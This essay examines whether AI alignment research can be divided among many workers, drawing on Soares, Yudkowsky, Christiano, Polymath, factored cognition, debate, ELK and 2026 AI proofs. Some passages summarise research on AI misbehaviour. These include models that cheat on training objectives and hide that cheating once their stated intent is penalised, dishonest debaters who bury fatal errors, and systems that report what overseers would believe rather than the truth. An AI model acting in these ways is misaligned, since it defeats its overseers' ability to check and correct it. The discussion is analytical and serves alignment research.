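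Threat-model clarification and agent foundations both rely heavily on argument, but threat-model clarification is much easier to divide among workers. Ten people can write up ten routes to harm while sharing only a few assumptions. In agent foundations, each step usually builds on the main result of the previous one. Feedback there can be quick, since the researcher needed only one toy example to find that her first definition depended on the units. But although a single counterexample can rule out a definition, no number of successful examples proves that it is the right one.

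Agendas also depend on each other's results. Africa gives the example of defining "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well only to serve hidden aims. The definition has to be precise enough that someone could write an evaluation and be confident that it tests the right thing. Until there is such a definition, people can write thousands of scenarios for deceptive behaviour and run them in parallel, but they can't be sure what the scores mean.

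### A theory that divides and experiments that do not

Suppose theorists want to prove that a training procedure leaves at most a 3% chance of unsafe behaviour. They show that unsafe behaviour requires at least one of three failures: the training data omit an important situation, training stops too early, or the model's behaviour drifts after release. They then write three lemmas, each stating that one of these failures has at most a 1% chance of happening.

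Three people can now prove the lemmas at the same time. Even if the third lemma's proof relies on the second lemma, the person writing it can assume the second lemma's statement without seeing its proof. The span of a theory can therefore be much shorter than its finished text suggests.

Combining the results is also simple. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the total risk is at most 1% + 1% + 1% = 3%, even if the failures tend to happen together. There is no such rule for combining experimental evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new model is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, counting them as independent makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

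Africa therefore classes proving a lemma as specified execution when the strategy is clear, along with jobs like running a standard set of tests on a new model. But someone first had to find the three failures and define "unsafe behaviour", and that work may have been as serial as the researcher's week. If the second lemma later turns out to be false, the theorists may also need a different list of lemmas, and some of the work on the other two will be wasted.

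Experiments can be just as hard to divide as definitions. Africa reports that Google DeepMind's work on debate went slowly even though the team was very strong and had access to automation. The team needed datasets for measuring improvement, and it ran into problems that were hard to anticipate, such as AI juries whose members' judgements were too similar. As with the researcher's definitions, extra staff could not have started on these problems before anyone knew they existed. Training models to debate is also difficult because each turn depends on the earlier ones, and feedback on a model's performance is infrequent and unreliable.

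A single unexpected result can have the same effect. Carlsmith cites Baker and colleagues (2025), who studied models that cheated to get a high score and whose written reasoning revealed the intention to cheat. Penalizing the stated intention in training hid the cheating without removing it. Another team that had spent those months planning experiments for a model that no longer cheated would have had to start again.

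Unlike serial definitions, serial experiments have steps that people know how to make faster. Carlsmith notes that experiments on AI models run at the speed of computers, while biologists wait for slower physical processes. Alignment researchers can also inspect and alter a model's internals directly, and as AI takes over the labour of running experiments, the human delay between them should shrink too. However, if scheming arises in pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training, researchers might need to repeat that stage under many conditions, and each step could become very expensive. Still, money can often reduce both w and f in the formula k(w + f) when the work is experimental.

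### Does ordinary science depend on conceptual work too?

A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that it underrates how much conceptual progress normal science needs. The reader had wanted to know how long neurotransmitters, the chemicals nerve cells use to signal each other, take to be reabsorbed after release. Some sources gave about one millisecond and others about ten.

The reader thinks the shorter figure measures something else. It seems to come from timing how long the chemical takes to clear from the gap between two cells, assuming it clears mainly because cells reabsorb it. If most of it drifts out of the gap instead, one millisecond is an accurate measure of how long that drift takes.

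The objection's next example is Emma, a hypothetical scientist who trusts only experiments. She repeats both measurements and gets the same two numbers. She tries other methods, most of which agree on ten milliseconds, and eventually concludes that biology is messy and results sometimes depend on the method. She never considers that one group was measuring something other than what it thought, because that is a conceptual thought and nobody wrote down the mistaken assumption. The reader expects some of the empirical alignment papers in Carlsmith's list to have the same flaw, though nobody can say in advance which ones.

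Carlsmith agreed in reply that normal science involves a lot of conceptual thinking, but said that his category depends on the tools for evaluating a result, not the skills needed to produce it. Someone had to think of the idea that the chemical drifts away before the cells reabsorb it, but biologists can plausibly test it.

This answers the objection as far as the classification goes, but the reader's example still matters for dividing work. If a hundred testers share a wrong assumption about what their scores measure, all hundred results are affected, and hiring another hundred testers only produces more results with the same problem. The project may then depend on one person noticing the mistake, which nobody could have assigned as a task in advance.

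The reader also pointed out that when an AI reviewer reports that a paper is missing a key idea, a person can usually check whether it is right, but there is no comparable way to check a report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that other fields face much the same difficulty, as long as the AI isn't deliberately withholding ideas. For instance, companies that want AI to suggest better network designs can test each suggestion, but they can't test whether the AI has overlooked a better one. Their strong commercial reasons to get good suggestions are a reason to expect work on the problem, but don't show that anyone has solved it.

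A similar disagreement followed *Alignment is not solved*. One commenter argued that people make fuzzy judgements throughout research, so nobody can separate them out and check them. An AI agent that writes the code for an experiment decides dozens of small things, such as what to plot and which patterns are interesting enough to report. The reply was that most of these choices arguably don't matter much. Leike also estimates in the post that his team spends only a very small fraction of its alignment research time on decisions based on research taste. But time spent is a poor guide to importance here, because the assumption about neurotransmitters would have taken a moment to question and it changed the answer by a factor of ten.

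## The argument that serial work sets the pace

The claim that serial work sets the pace of alignment research began as an argument about economic growth. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, asked whether a world with a slower economy would have a better chance of surviving advanced AI. He thought growth was one of the main reasons life is better now than in the Middle Ages. But he expected the long-run future to depend on a race between "Friendly AI", which would reliably keep goals that are good for people, and powerful AI built without that assurance.

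Yudkowsky thought the extra researchers and computers of a richer world would help unfriendly AI more than friendly AI. Friendly AI seemed to him more mathematical and more dependent on insight. It needed, for example, a theory of how an AI could rewrite itself repeatedly without changing its goals. The builders of unfriendly AI could combine many separate pieces and use computing power to make up for poor understanding. He therefore preferred a world in which unfriendly AI was due in 2055 to one in which it was due in 2035.

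### The odds Yudkowsky gave

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, split this argument into a list of claims. He saw no case for giving any of them more than a 50% chance, and he put the chance that all were true below 1%. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look improbable by listing enough conditions for it, even a moon landing that has already happened. Then he gave his own odds:

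- 5:1 to 10:1 that the long-run future depends on the goals of a self-improving AI
- 2:1 to 4:1 that Friendly AI contains insight-heavy problems that divide badly, compared with the many cobbled-together designs that might produce unfriendly AI
- 10:1 or better that today's growth affects the distant future mainly through AI research

If the last figure is exactly 10:1, multiplying the three gives a probability between about 50% and 66%. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the claim about dividing the work. Yudkowsky called it the main weak point, but he thought the opposite claim, that Friendly AI divides better than unfriendly AI, had even less support.

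Christiano replied with a comparison to a dam that is safe only if its builders understand the theory first. He argued that it would be odd to conclude that hiring more people makes the dam more dangerous on the grounds that one of them might stumble on a crude way to build it too soon. But a dam usually has one owner, who can wait for the theory, whereas Yudkowsky had in mind a race in which whoever finds the crude method first may use it.

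Neither of them had data, but part of Yudkowsky's comparison has held up well. *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), a podcast interview, mentions OpenAI's finding that the computing power behind the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold in six years. Spending drove that growth, which shows that work on AI capabilities can use huge resources, but not whether alignment research can.

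### A thousand person-years

Nate Soares, who was then running MIRI, gave a numerical version of the argument in 2022. He was answering researchers who admitted that their work made AI more capable but said it advanced alignment even more. They were appealing to differential technological development. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) describes this as the idea that humanity should slow the development of dangerous technologies and speed up those that improve safety, and traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. By that standard, work that produces two units of alignment progress for each unit of capability progress may look worthwhile.

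Soares imagines that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in 180 separate chunks of five years each. The other 100 come in four chunks of 25 years each, none of which can be finished faster. The four long chunks can run side by side, so the span is 25 years.

Forty people can finish in exactly that time if the work is assigned well. Four of them take one long chunk each, and the other 36 do five short chunks each, one after another, for a total of 180 short chunks.

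| People | Years to finish |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 50 |
| 40 | 25 |
| 184 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 25 |

With 184 people, the short chunks are done after five years, and 180 of them then have nothing to do for twenty years while the other four people finish.

Now suppose that AGI is 26 years away, so that the forty people would finish with a year to spare. Someone offers to complete all 900 person-years of short work immediately, through research that also brings AGI two years closer. This would finish 90% of the work and lose 8% of the time. But AGI would then arrive after 24 years, when each of the four long chunks still needs another year. Soares calls the lost two years "a death sentence". The short chunks would have been ready in time anyway, so finishing them early gained nothing.

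The result depends heavily on the assumption that AGI is 26 years away. If it were forty years away, the four would still finish with thirteen years to spare. If it were fifteen years away, they would fail with or without the bargain. Losing two years changes the outcome only if AGI was originally due between 25 and 27 years from now. If AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next fifty years, the bargain lowers the chance of finishing from 50% to 46%. That is a serious loss, but a big enough benefit could outweigh it.

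The bargain may also be worth taking if the field is small. Twenty people need 50 years to finish, because they are too few to get through the short chunks faster. If AGI is 40 years away, they fail. If they accept the bargain, AGI comes after 38 years, but they only have to do the four long chunks, which takes 25 years.

So the model supports Soares's advice only if enough people are already doing the work that can be divided. He suggests that a realistic team for the short chunks would be 1,800 people over ten years, with one in ten doing the job correctly half the time. At that rate twenty people do as much as one good worker, so replacing the 36 good workers would take 720. The technical AI safety field had about 600 people in the 2025 count. The comparison means little, because Soares made up his numbers to illustrate a point and says his real picture is more complicated. Still, he states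 flatly that serial labour is the bottleneck, and his model doesn't show this for a field of the present size.

### Why Soares thinks researchers do not "stack"

In 2023 Soares gave a second reason to expect a long wait, which is that he thinks the leading alignment researchers don't "stack". By his definition, researchers stack if a team with four times as many highly skilled people finishes in about a quarter of the time. In his view, Yudkowsky's and Christiano's programmes don't help each other, and when John Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy arrived, each started work in a new direction.

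Soares's explanation is that there are an enormous number of possible approaches and that most people can make progress only by following an intuition. Few people have a promising intuition about alignment, and those who do rarely have the same one. He considers this healthy because he thinks many fields began the same way. But if every approach would take thirty years to succeed, adding a hundred new ones would not shorten the wait. One reader found it odd to assume a fixed time. If the time is random, extra approaches do shorten the wait.

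The evidence for this is weak. Soares's five examples are all people known for starting their own research programmes, so we would expect them to work in different directions. He also reports that he tried several times to get research leaders to combine their efforts and failed. One commenter replied that good researchers are rarely good managers, and that even experienced managers often fail.

Another commenter blamed the culture of the online forums where much of this work appears. University researchers have to build on earlier results because journals won't publish an old idea in slightly more elegant notation, whereas forum readers reward people who invent their own formalism. If that is the reason, researchers fail to build on one another's work partly because of what the field rewards, and a different institution might do better.

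Soares also thinks support staff and a few like-minded colleagues could make a leading researcher about twice as fast, a concession that weakens his earlier model. Each of the 25-year chunks would then take 12.5 years, which saves about six times as much time as is lost in the bargain with the capabilities researcher. Extra people would therefore be useful even on the serial chunks, as assistants.

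### Does alignment need new concepts?

The full argument has four premises: alignment needs concepts that nobody has yet, they must be found in sequence, each takes years or perhaps a generation to find, and advanced AI will arrive before those years have passed. If someone gave each premise an 80% chance and treated them as independent, the chance that all four hold would be about 41%. But the premises are not independent, since a person who thinks the missing concepts are deep will probably also expect them to come slowly.

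Some critics reject the first premise. One argued that alignment is engineering, because its aim is to make something rather than understand something that already exists. Engineers reached space and went from vacuum tubes to microchips by improving and combining many components. No single insight solved either problem, and the critic thinks it would be a mistake to look for one in alignment.

People who share MIRI's outlook can reply that engineers divide a problem successfully once the science is in place. According to *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, engineers in the 1930s already had Newtonian mechanics, knew roughly which kinds of chemicals might serve as fuel and understood light metals such as aluminium. They still had to find the best fuels and a heat shield and work out how to fly to the moon, but separate teams could take on these problems. A similar effort in 1650, before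 Newton's mechanics, would have had much less work to divide. The disagreement is therefore about whether alignment already has its equivalent of Newtonian mechanics. There is some evidence for both sides, since learning theory and probability are mature subjects but there is still no accepted definition of a goal.

John Maxwell raised a related objection in a comment on *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* (Bensinger, 2019), which reproduces part of the podcast. He couldn't think of a grand theory that had been useful in computer security. Widely used codes rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, though nobody has proved that factoring them is hard. He concluded that safety may depend mostly on details.

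Cryptography is a mixed example, however. It manages without that proof, but it needed the concept of public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock a message and only the recipient can unlock it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published that idea in 1976. The next step came quickly, and within about a year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had found a practical system based on factoring.

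Christiano describes a third way to proceed without a theory. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, he says he would most like a full understanding on paper of how to train an AI to do what people want. Without that understanding, developers could still "wing it" by testing systems in strange situations, seeing what fails and finding good enough substitutes for what people value. Even if that went badly, he puts the chance that things would turn out well at more than one in three, because people might see the danger and hold back.

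Christiano had also lowered his standard for success. Some years earlier he had thought an AI would need to understand exactly what people want over the very long term. By 2019 he thought it might be enough for an AI to respect people's short-term wishes well enough that they stayed informed, stayed in control and could correct mistakes later. A less demanding goal may need fewer new concepts. But someone still has to define "staying in control", and Christiano still put the chance that people would fail and lose most of the future's value in the tens of percent.

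### Do new concepts come in sequence?

Soares supports this premise with two examples from history. He doubts that anyone could have arrived at Einstein's general relativity, or at Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without some researcher going off to "a mountain lair" for several years to rework the concepts.

General relativity does look like a chain of dependent steps. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight, but nobody could have started on the theory's equations then. By 1912 this realisation had led him to the idea that gravity is a curvature of space and time, which required mathematics he didn't know. His friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, showed him that others had already developed it. Together they published a theory with the wrong equations in 1913, and Einstein found the right ones in November 1915.

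But the whole chain took eight years, and Einstein did not work in isolation. Grossmann supplied a crucial step, and in the last months the mathematician David Hilbert was working on the same equations. Grothendieck worked even more closely with others. He did his main work in the 1960s at an institute near Paris, where he ran a famous seminar, gave parts of the programme to students and wrote his main treatise with Jean Dieudonné. He withdrew to a village near the Pyrenees only in 1991. Both cases suggest that one person may have to set the direction while several others speed up the work.

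One problem in the history of computer science was much more like defining a goal. In 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that could decide whether any statement of logic is valid. To prove that none exists, someone had to define "mechanical procedure". In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each published a definition, and Emil Post independently wrote one much like Turing's. Church's and Turing's definitions looked very different, but Turing proved that they cover the same functions.

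When definitions from different starting points agree, that is evidence that they have captured something real. Several attempts at once can therefore partly check each other, which is a reason to make them. The extra attempt also helped persuade Kurt Gödel, who had found Church's proposal unconvincing but accepted Turing's. But having several people at work may not have saved much time, since they all depended on Gödel's 1931 results and finished within months of each other.

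Anyone can pick examples to suit either side. A reader of Soares's 2023 post recalled great minds who had worked together on a problem and succeeded. Another answered with a list of well-staffed projects that came to little, including Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the nuclear-powered Project Orion spacecraft. Stories about solitary thinkers are also biased, because people forget most of those who spent eight years on an idea and got nowhere. One of the site's readers suggested correcting for this bias by listing important discoveries according to some neutral rule and checking how people made each of them.

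### Does each step take a generation?

In the worst case Soares describes, progress is slower than it was for general relativity. He thinks technical fields often form around concepts that are subtly wrong. The people who built the field are too used to these concepts to replace them, and outsiders don't know enough to do it. Progress then has to wait for students who have learned the flawed framework thoroughly but are young enough to recognize its flaws. If alignment needs three such changes, he thinks even 25 years would be fast.

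He quotes the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth is accepted because its opponents eventually die. But Planck was talking about how long scientists take to accept a discovery, which may be much longer than they take to make it. Only the few companies that build the most advanced AI would have to adopt an alignment method, not a whole profession.

Planck's own career fits his remark poorly. He was 42 when he introduced the quantum of energy in 1900, and in his late forties when he became one of the first prominent supporters of Einstein's special relativity. The next revolution in physics, quantum mechanics, fits Soares's account better, though not perfectly. It took shape 25 years after Planck's discovery, and two of its creators, Werner Heisenberg and Paul Dirac, were both 23, but Max Born was 42 and Erwin Schrödinger 38. Once the physicists had the necessary ideas,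 they also produced several versions of the theory within about a year.

A reader of Soares's 2023 post estimated that a difficult new field needs 30 or 40 years to mature, and could not think of any group that had shortened this time. The reader also estimated that alignment was 10 or 15 years old, which would leave roughly 15 to 30 more years.

Molecular biology is a possible counterexample. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA. By 1966 biologists had the complete genetic code, which links 64 three-letter "words" of DNA to the parts of a protein. They first had to establish that the code existed and find a way to read one word. After that, several laboratories could work on different words at the same time. Thirteen years is a long time by the standards of current AI forecasts, but about half of what the toy model assumes for a single chunk.

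### Is the deadline too close?

Soares expects a few years at most between the first primitive AGI and AI that people can no longer control. In a conversation he invents, a capabilities researcher says those years will be the best time for alignment research, because there will be a real artificial mind to study. Money and talent will also pour in, the researcher says, so a few calendar years could contain a great many researcher-years. Soares answers that this helps only if little of the remaining work is serial, because a field that has to rethink its foundations three times can't do so in five years, however many people work in it.

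That answer is sound if the work has that form, but it makes the argument harder to use for choosing what to work on. If the serial part takes 25 years and AGI is five years away, the people doing serial work will fail too. The only remedies are to delay AGI or to shorten the serial part, perhaps by using AI researchers that think faster than people.

One reader therefore proposed that researchers act as if Soares is wrong and experiments on current systems can succeed. The reader thought that if alignment does need decades of new concepts, humanity is probably doomed whatever anyone does. Soares also plans for a future in which success is possible, but he assumes that AGI arrives later, not that the problem is easier. He says that decades of research would take longer than he expects humanity to have, but that when he imagines a future in which things go well, it usually includes more time.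 Which plan is better depends on whether an easier problem or a later AGI is more likely, and neither the reader nor Soares gives numbers for that.

### Does faster progress use up serial time?

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, objected in 2013 that economic growth has the opposite effect to the one Yudkowsky claimed. She thought growth was more like slowing time down than speeding it up, because when an economy grows without a larger population, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One person can then do in sequence work that would otherwise have passed through several people, each starting from ignorance. Even self-driving cars and better coffee lids give researchers more time to think.

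In the toy model, Grace is right if growth speeds everyone up equally. If everyone works 10% faster, the 25-year chunks take 22.7 years and AGI arrives after 23.6 instead of 26, so the researchers still finish first. Growth does harm if it speeds up AI development more than thinking, for example by paying for more AI researchers and computers. Yudkowsky expected a wealthier world to have more AI researchers, while Grace thought their number needn't change much. AI research has since expanded enormously, which favours Yudkowsky on this point, although general economic growth explains only part of that expansion.

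Christiano's view has changed less than the field has. In 2015 he thought faster AI progress might leave society less prepared but might also help with other threats to humanity's survival, and he was very unsure which effect was larger (*Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group*, notes of a conversation with Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving). Four years later he called faster progress "roughly a wash" over the long term. He explained that increasing all AI work by one unit makes everything happen sooner, and that improving the outcome requires changing which problems get solved first.

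This reasoning assumes that alignment speeds up along with everything else. In Soares's model, that would happen if every worker became 8% faster, and the order of events would stay the same. But if the field hired 8% more people for every kind of work, AGI could come sooner while the four long chunks still took 25 years. Rob Bensinger disagreed with Christiano on this point, writing that he would take it as bad news if AI progress had sped up across the board.

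Christiano also had a reason to think that time late in the process is worth more than time now. If companies use all the available computing power early, later progress may be steadier. If they hold back and then invest heavily once AI can replace a lot of human labour, progress may come in a sudden burst, which would leave little time to solve the problems after they become obvious. A year at that stage could be more useful than several years today for research that needs an advanced model to study, but the timing makes no difference for a chain of definitions that someone could continue now with a whiteboard.

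### Can anyone tell which work is serial?

To act on the argument, a researcher has to know which work belongs to the long chunks. Soares's rule of thumb is that work close to observing how current systems behave can be done in parallel, while work that needs the right theoretical framework is more serial. His clearest example of parallel work is many people someday studying the first artificial mind with good tools for looking inside it. He puts theories of minds and optimization at the serial end, and much of today's alignment research somewhere in between.

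The rule leaves even sympathetic readers unsure about important cases. One reader of Soares's 2022 post, *A note about differential technological development*, asked which parts of Anthropic's research Soares thought were using up serial time. The reader took him to mean that work on transformer circuits, which traces how language models compute their answers, mostly speeds up parallel research, but doubted that Soares believed this. If the circuits work leads to new concepts of what a model is doing, then some of it belongs in the long chunks.

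A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2013 argument thought that institutions can also change whether work is serial or parallel, since peer review and similar practices already let mathematicians explore new areas quickly by dividing up work that looks naturally serial. To another commenter, keeping an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself seemed a technical problem, for which the field could eventually recruit plenty of mathematicians. Giving an AI the right goals in the first place seemed more philosophical, and there were far fewer suitable philosophers to recruit. If so, some of the delay that seems to come from steps that must be done in order may come from a shortage of people who can take the next step, which a funder could help address.

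## Attempts to divide conceptual work

Researchers have tried several times to divide hard conceptual work among many people. These attempts help show whether such work must be done in sequence or is only usually done that way. Some researchers gave each person a small part of a problem, while others let many people try the whole problem.

### Ten minutes at a time

The most radical attempt began with an idea of Paul Christiano's. The factored cognition hypothesis is that people can solve hard problems by breaking them into small tasks, each of which someone can do without knowing about the others. Ought (2018), a nonprofit that set out to test this, wanted to give the tasks to individual workers "who don't know the big picture".

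Christiano hoped to use the idea to train AI. Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher who worked on it, explained the plan on the podcast AXRP (2021). A developer trains a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then answers a bigger question by passing parts of it to the model, and the developer trains a second model to imitate the person and the first model working together. After many rounds, the latest model stands in for a very large tree of people consulting one another.

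If the hypothesis is true, a lot of conceptual work could be much less serial than it looks. Suppose everyone in such a tree works for ten minutes and has five helpers, and there are six levels of helpers below the person at the top. The tree contains 19,531 people, who do about 3,255 hours of work, or nearly two working years. If everyone asks all five questions at once, the answer is ready in 70 minutes. But if each question depends on the answer to the one before, only one person can work at a time, and the answer takes the full 3,255 hours. To save time, people must write down most of the small tasks before seeing any answers.

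The researcher who spent a week defining a goal could not have divided the work in advance. A stranger could have checked in ten minutes whether doubling the payoffs changed the score, but only after she suspected a problem with the units.

*Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes a simple version of factored cognition that volunteers tried in late 2018. Each player spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming problem and then passed the notes and code to a player who had never seen them. One problem of this kind asks for the smallest cube for which exactly five arrangements of its digits are cubes.

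The players solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One player recalled opening a ten-page document that took the whole ten minutes to read. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which didn't require understanding the larger problem. Bugs were harder to hand over, because finding one often meant understanding both the problem and the code.

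Catching up can make a relay much slower than one person working alone. If a problem takes one person five hours, and each newcomer needs seven of their ten minutes to catch up, the relay needs a hundred players and almost seventeen hours. The players also took turns, so even a perfect relay would have been no faster than one person. The trial tested whether people can do hard thinking by passing it from one person to another, which a tree of helpers would also require, but it did not test whether many people can do it at once.

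Goldhaber thought the results supported few conclusions, since the groups might have struggled because of the choice of problems, the teams or the software. Some supporters of factored cognition were counting on much larger trees of subtasks, with software doing some of the splitting, and had never expected a few people to solve hard exercises this way.

### When every part looks sound

Debate also depends on splitting arguments. When an argument is too long for the judge to check, the debaters choose one disputed part, split it again, and continue until they reach something small enough to check. Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*, 2020) tested this with human debaters and judges. They fixed several faults in the rules but could not fix what they called the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

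For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that the product of two primes, each about 300 digits long, is itself prime. The debater divides the possible divisors up to the number's square root into a thousand ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no divisor. Exactly one of these thousand claims is false. The honest debater knows that the number is not prime, because a computer can establish that quickly without finding a divisor. Finding the divisor is much harder. Without it, the honest debater has to guess which range to dispute, and 999 times out of a thousand the debate moves on to a true claim.

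*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why it is hard to avoid this by checking everything. An AI system's reasoning may be short in a form that another AI can judge, but far too long to write out in steps that a person can judge. The debate can therefore follow only one path through the pieces. Theorists have since designed debates that avoid the problem in formal models, but these designs require extra assumptions.

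In the example, the honest debater's evidence came from a test of the whole number. Someone who had seen only one range would have had no reason for doubt. A division of labour in which nobody sees the whole can lose this kind of evidence.

Colleagues rarely hide errors on purpose, and a research team can often check every step of an argument. This works well when the steps have definite answers. But suppose a conceptual argument has a hundred steps, and a different reviewer checks each one and is 99% sure it is right. If errors in different steps are independent, the chance that every step is right is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the argument probably contains a mistake even though every reviewer would approve.

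### Mathematics in public

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a problem together in public. Participants in the first Polymath project looked for a new proof of a theorem about patterns in high-dimensional grids. Gowers suggested an approach at the start and asked people to post small ideas early instead of working them out alone. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 mathematical comments, and Gowers then announced that they had probably succeeded.

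A later Polymath project shows more clearly what a group can divide. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, who had worked alone for years, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. His proof had three stages, and each passed little more than a few numbers to the next. Participants could therefore improve the stages separately, and within months they had lowered 70 million to 4,680. The next method came from two people working separately. James Maynard used it to reach 600, and Terence Tao, who was leading the Polymath project, had found much the same method. The group adopted it and lowered the figure to 246 in 2014.

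According to *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025), Polymath's moderators had to review the contributions and fit them together, which would have made them a bottleneck in a much larger project. Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 partly to try another way of working.

The project studied magmas, which are sets with a rule for combining any two members into one. Rock-paper-scissors is a magma if combining two moves gives the winner. The order of the two moves makes no difference, so it obeys the commutative law. But if you combine rock with paper, and then the result with scissors, you get scissors. If you combine paper with scissors first, and then rock with the result, you get rock. So it breaks the associative law, which proves that the commutative law does not imply the associative law.

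The participants asked whether each of the 4,694 simplest laws implies each of the others, a total of 22,028,942 questions. More than fifty people answered all of them in about seven months. If one law implies a second and the second implies a third, the first implies the third. Using this fact and a symmetry between the laws, they established all 8.2 million true implications from direct proofs of only 10,657.

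Contributors could work on a few implications with a single technique, without understanding anyone else's work. An idea that failed on a hard question often settled some easier ones. Everyone submitted proofs in Lean, which lets a computer check every step, so strangers did not have to trust each other. Bolan and colleagues also credit the project's precise goal, which let people measure how much work was left.

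Even here, about two dozen questions needed constructions of their own, and the hardest took several months. Automatic methods and standard techniques quickly settled most of the others. A related question about finite magmas remained open despite a lot of effort. Extra people would have helped little with the last few problems unless they brought new ideas.

The organisers had also chosen a subject that they expected to divide well, so their success is weak evidence about subjects that seem harder to divide. Bolan and colleagues contrast the project with an earlier effort to write out a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture in Lean. That group spent much of its first few days deciding how to express the mathematics of Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty. This took only days because entropy already had an accepted definition, whereas agent foundations has no accepted definition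 of a goal.

### A prize for an alignment problem

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report the information it has. Suppose a system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show, and a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. The system may have the information that the diamond is gone. But if people trained it by rewarding answers that looked right to them, it may have learned to report whatever a person watching the camera would believe.

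The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, offered prizes for solutions in January and February 2022. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. In *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, ARC says that the first 30 proposals it judged came from 25 people, eight of whom won money.

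Each entrant tried the whole problem independently. ARC could judge so many proposals because it could reject one quickly by describing a situation in which the training method would still produce a system that gives misleading answers. It also published counterexamples that later entrants could use. In the comments on *prizes for elk proposals*, one participant posted two rough ideas that ARC thought its existing counterexamples already covered. The participant could learn this without spending months on the ideas.

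Many people can therefore attempt a conceptual problem at once, provided that somebody has described it well and can reject bad answers easily. But a counterexample can only eliminate proposals, and ELK remained unsolved after 197 of them. ARC later went back to trying to make an idea precise, in a paper on an open problem that had become central to its approach. The problem was how to formalize the "presumption of independence", which roughly means treating two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection between them.

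Readers of Soares's posts have suggested other ways to speed up theoretical work. Some proposed giving researchers assistants, tutors in unfamiliar mathematics, or someone to cook and mow the lawn, which would shorten the steps without dividing them. Another reader proposed a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine learning theorist and a manager, in the hope that 1% would succeed. If each team independently had a 1% chance, a hundred teams would have a 63% chance of at least one success. A critic replied that this was the familiar strategy of independent attempts and did not make the serial work any more parallel.

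One reader's estimate bears on Soares's failed attempts to get research leaders to combine their efforts. Judging by experience in universities, the reader guessed that only one pair of competent researchers in 200 to 1,000 shares a similar view of a new problem and gets on well enough to make each other more productive. At that rate, the chance that ten researchers include even one such pair is between about 4% and 20%, while a hundred researchers, who form over a hundred times as many pairs, should include between 5 and 25. If the guess is anywhere near right, Soares's failures are weak evidence about whether alignment theorists can work together, and a larger field would produce more good partnerships.

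### Old conjectures fall in weeks

In autumn 2026, AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) lists three months of OpenAI's results, including proofs about the equations of fluid motion and the distribution of prime numbers. Two other results show in more detail how this work bears on the claim that deep theory takes decades.

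The first concerns how sharply waves can focus. In 1991 Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, that waves focus very strongly only for brief periods, so the effect is much milder at a typical moment. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (杨, 2026), mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. In 2025 one of them, Hong Wang, worked with Joshua Zahl to settle a related problem, the Kakeya conjecture, in three dimensions. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved local smoothing in every dimension, which also settles Kakeya in every dimension. A Lean version followed the next day. The key to the proof was a new auxiliary equation, so the models had to invent something as well as calculate.

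The second is the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. In a finite-dimensional space over the complex numbers, every operator maps at least one line into itself. Mathematicians had long asked whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. On 2 December Anthropic published a five-page proof by Claude that the answer is no.

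Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts the history of work on the invariant subspace problem. Human mathematicians proved important special cases in 1954 and 1973, and in the 1980s they found counterexamples in a broader class of spaces. In October 2026 OpenAI produced a construction for an easier version of the problem. Claude was already working on the full problem when it read this construction on 5 November, and it had a proof by 14 November. OpenAI's construction keeps certain blocks of the operator separate, while Claude's links copies of the same block through small disturbances.

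These steps came in sequence, since Claude built on OpenAI's result, but each took days or weeks. The example shows that a faster or better worker can complete a chain of dependent steps in much less time. This undermines Soares's assumption that nobody can finish a 25-year chunk early, but it doesn't show that theory can be divided.

The decades of human effort on such problems may also be less informative than they seem. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports on OpenAI's proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, a hypothetical irregularity connected with the prime numbers, do not exist. Andrew Granville and other number theorists had tried for decades to prove this. Within weeks, mathematicians working with AI published simpler proofs. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, shortened the proof to three pages while looking for one that used more elementary classical tools.

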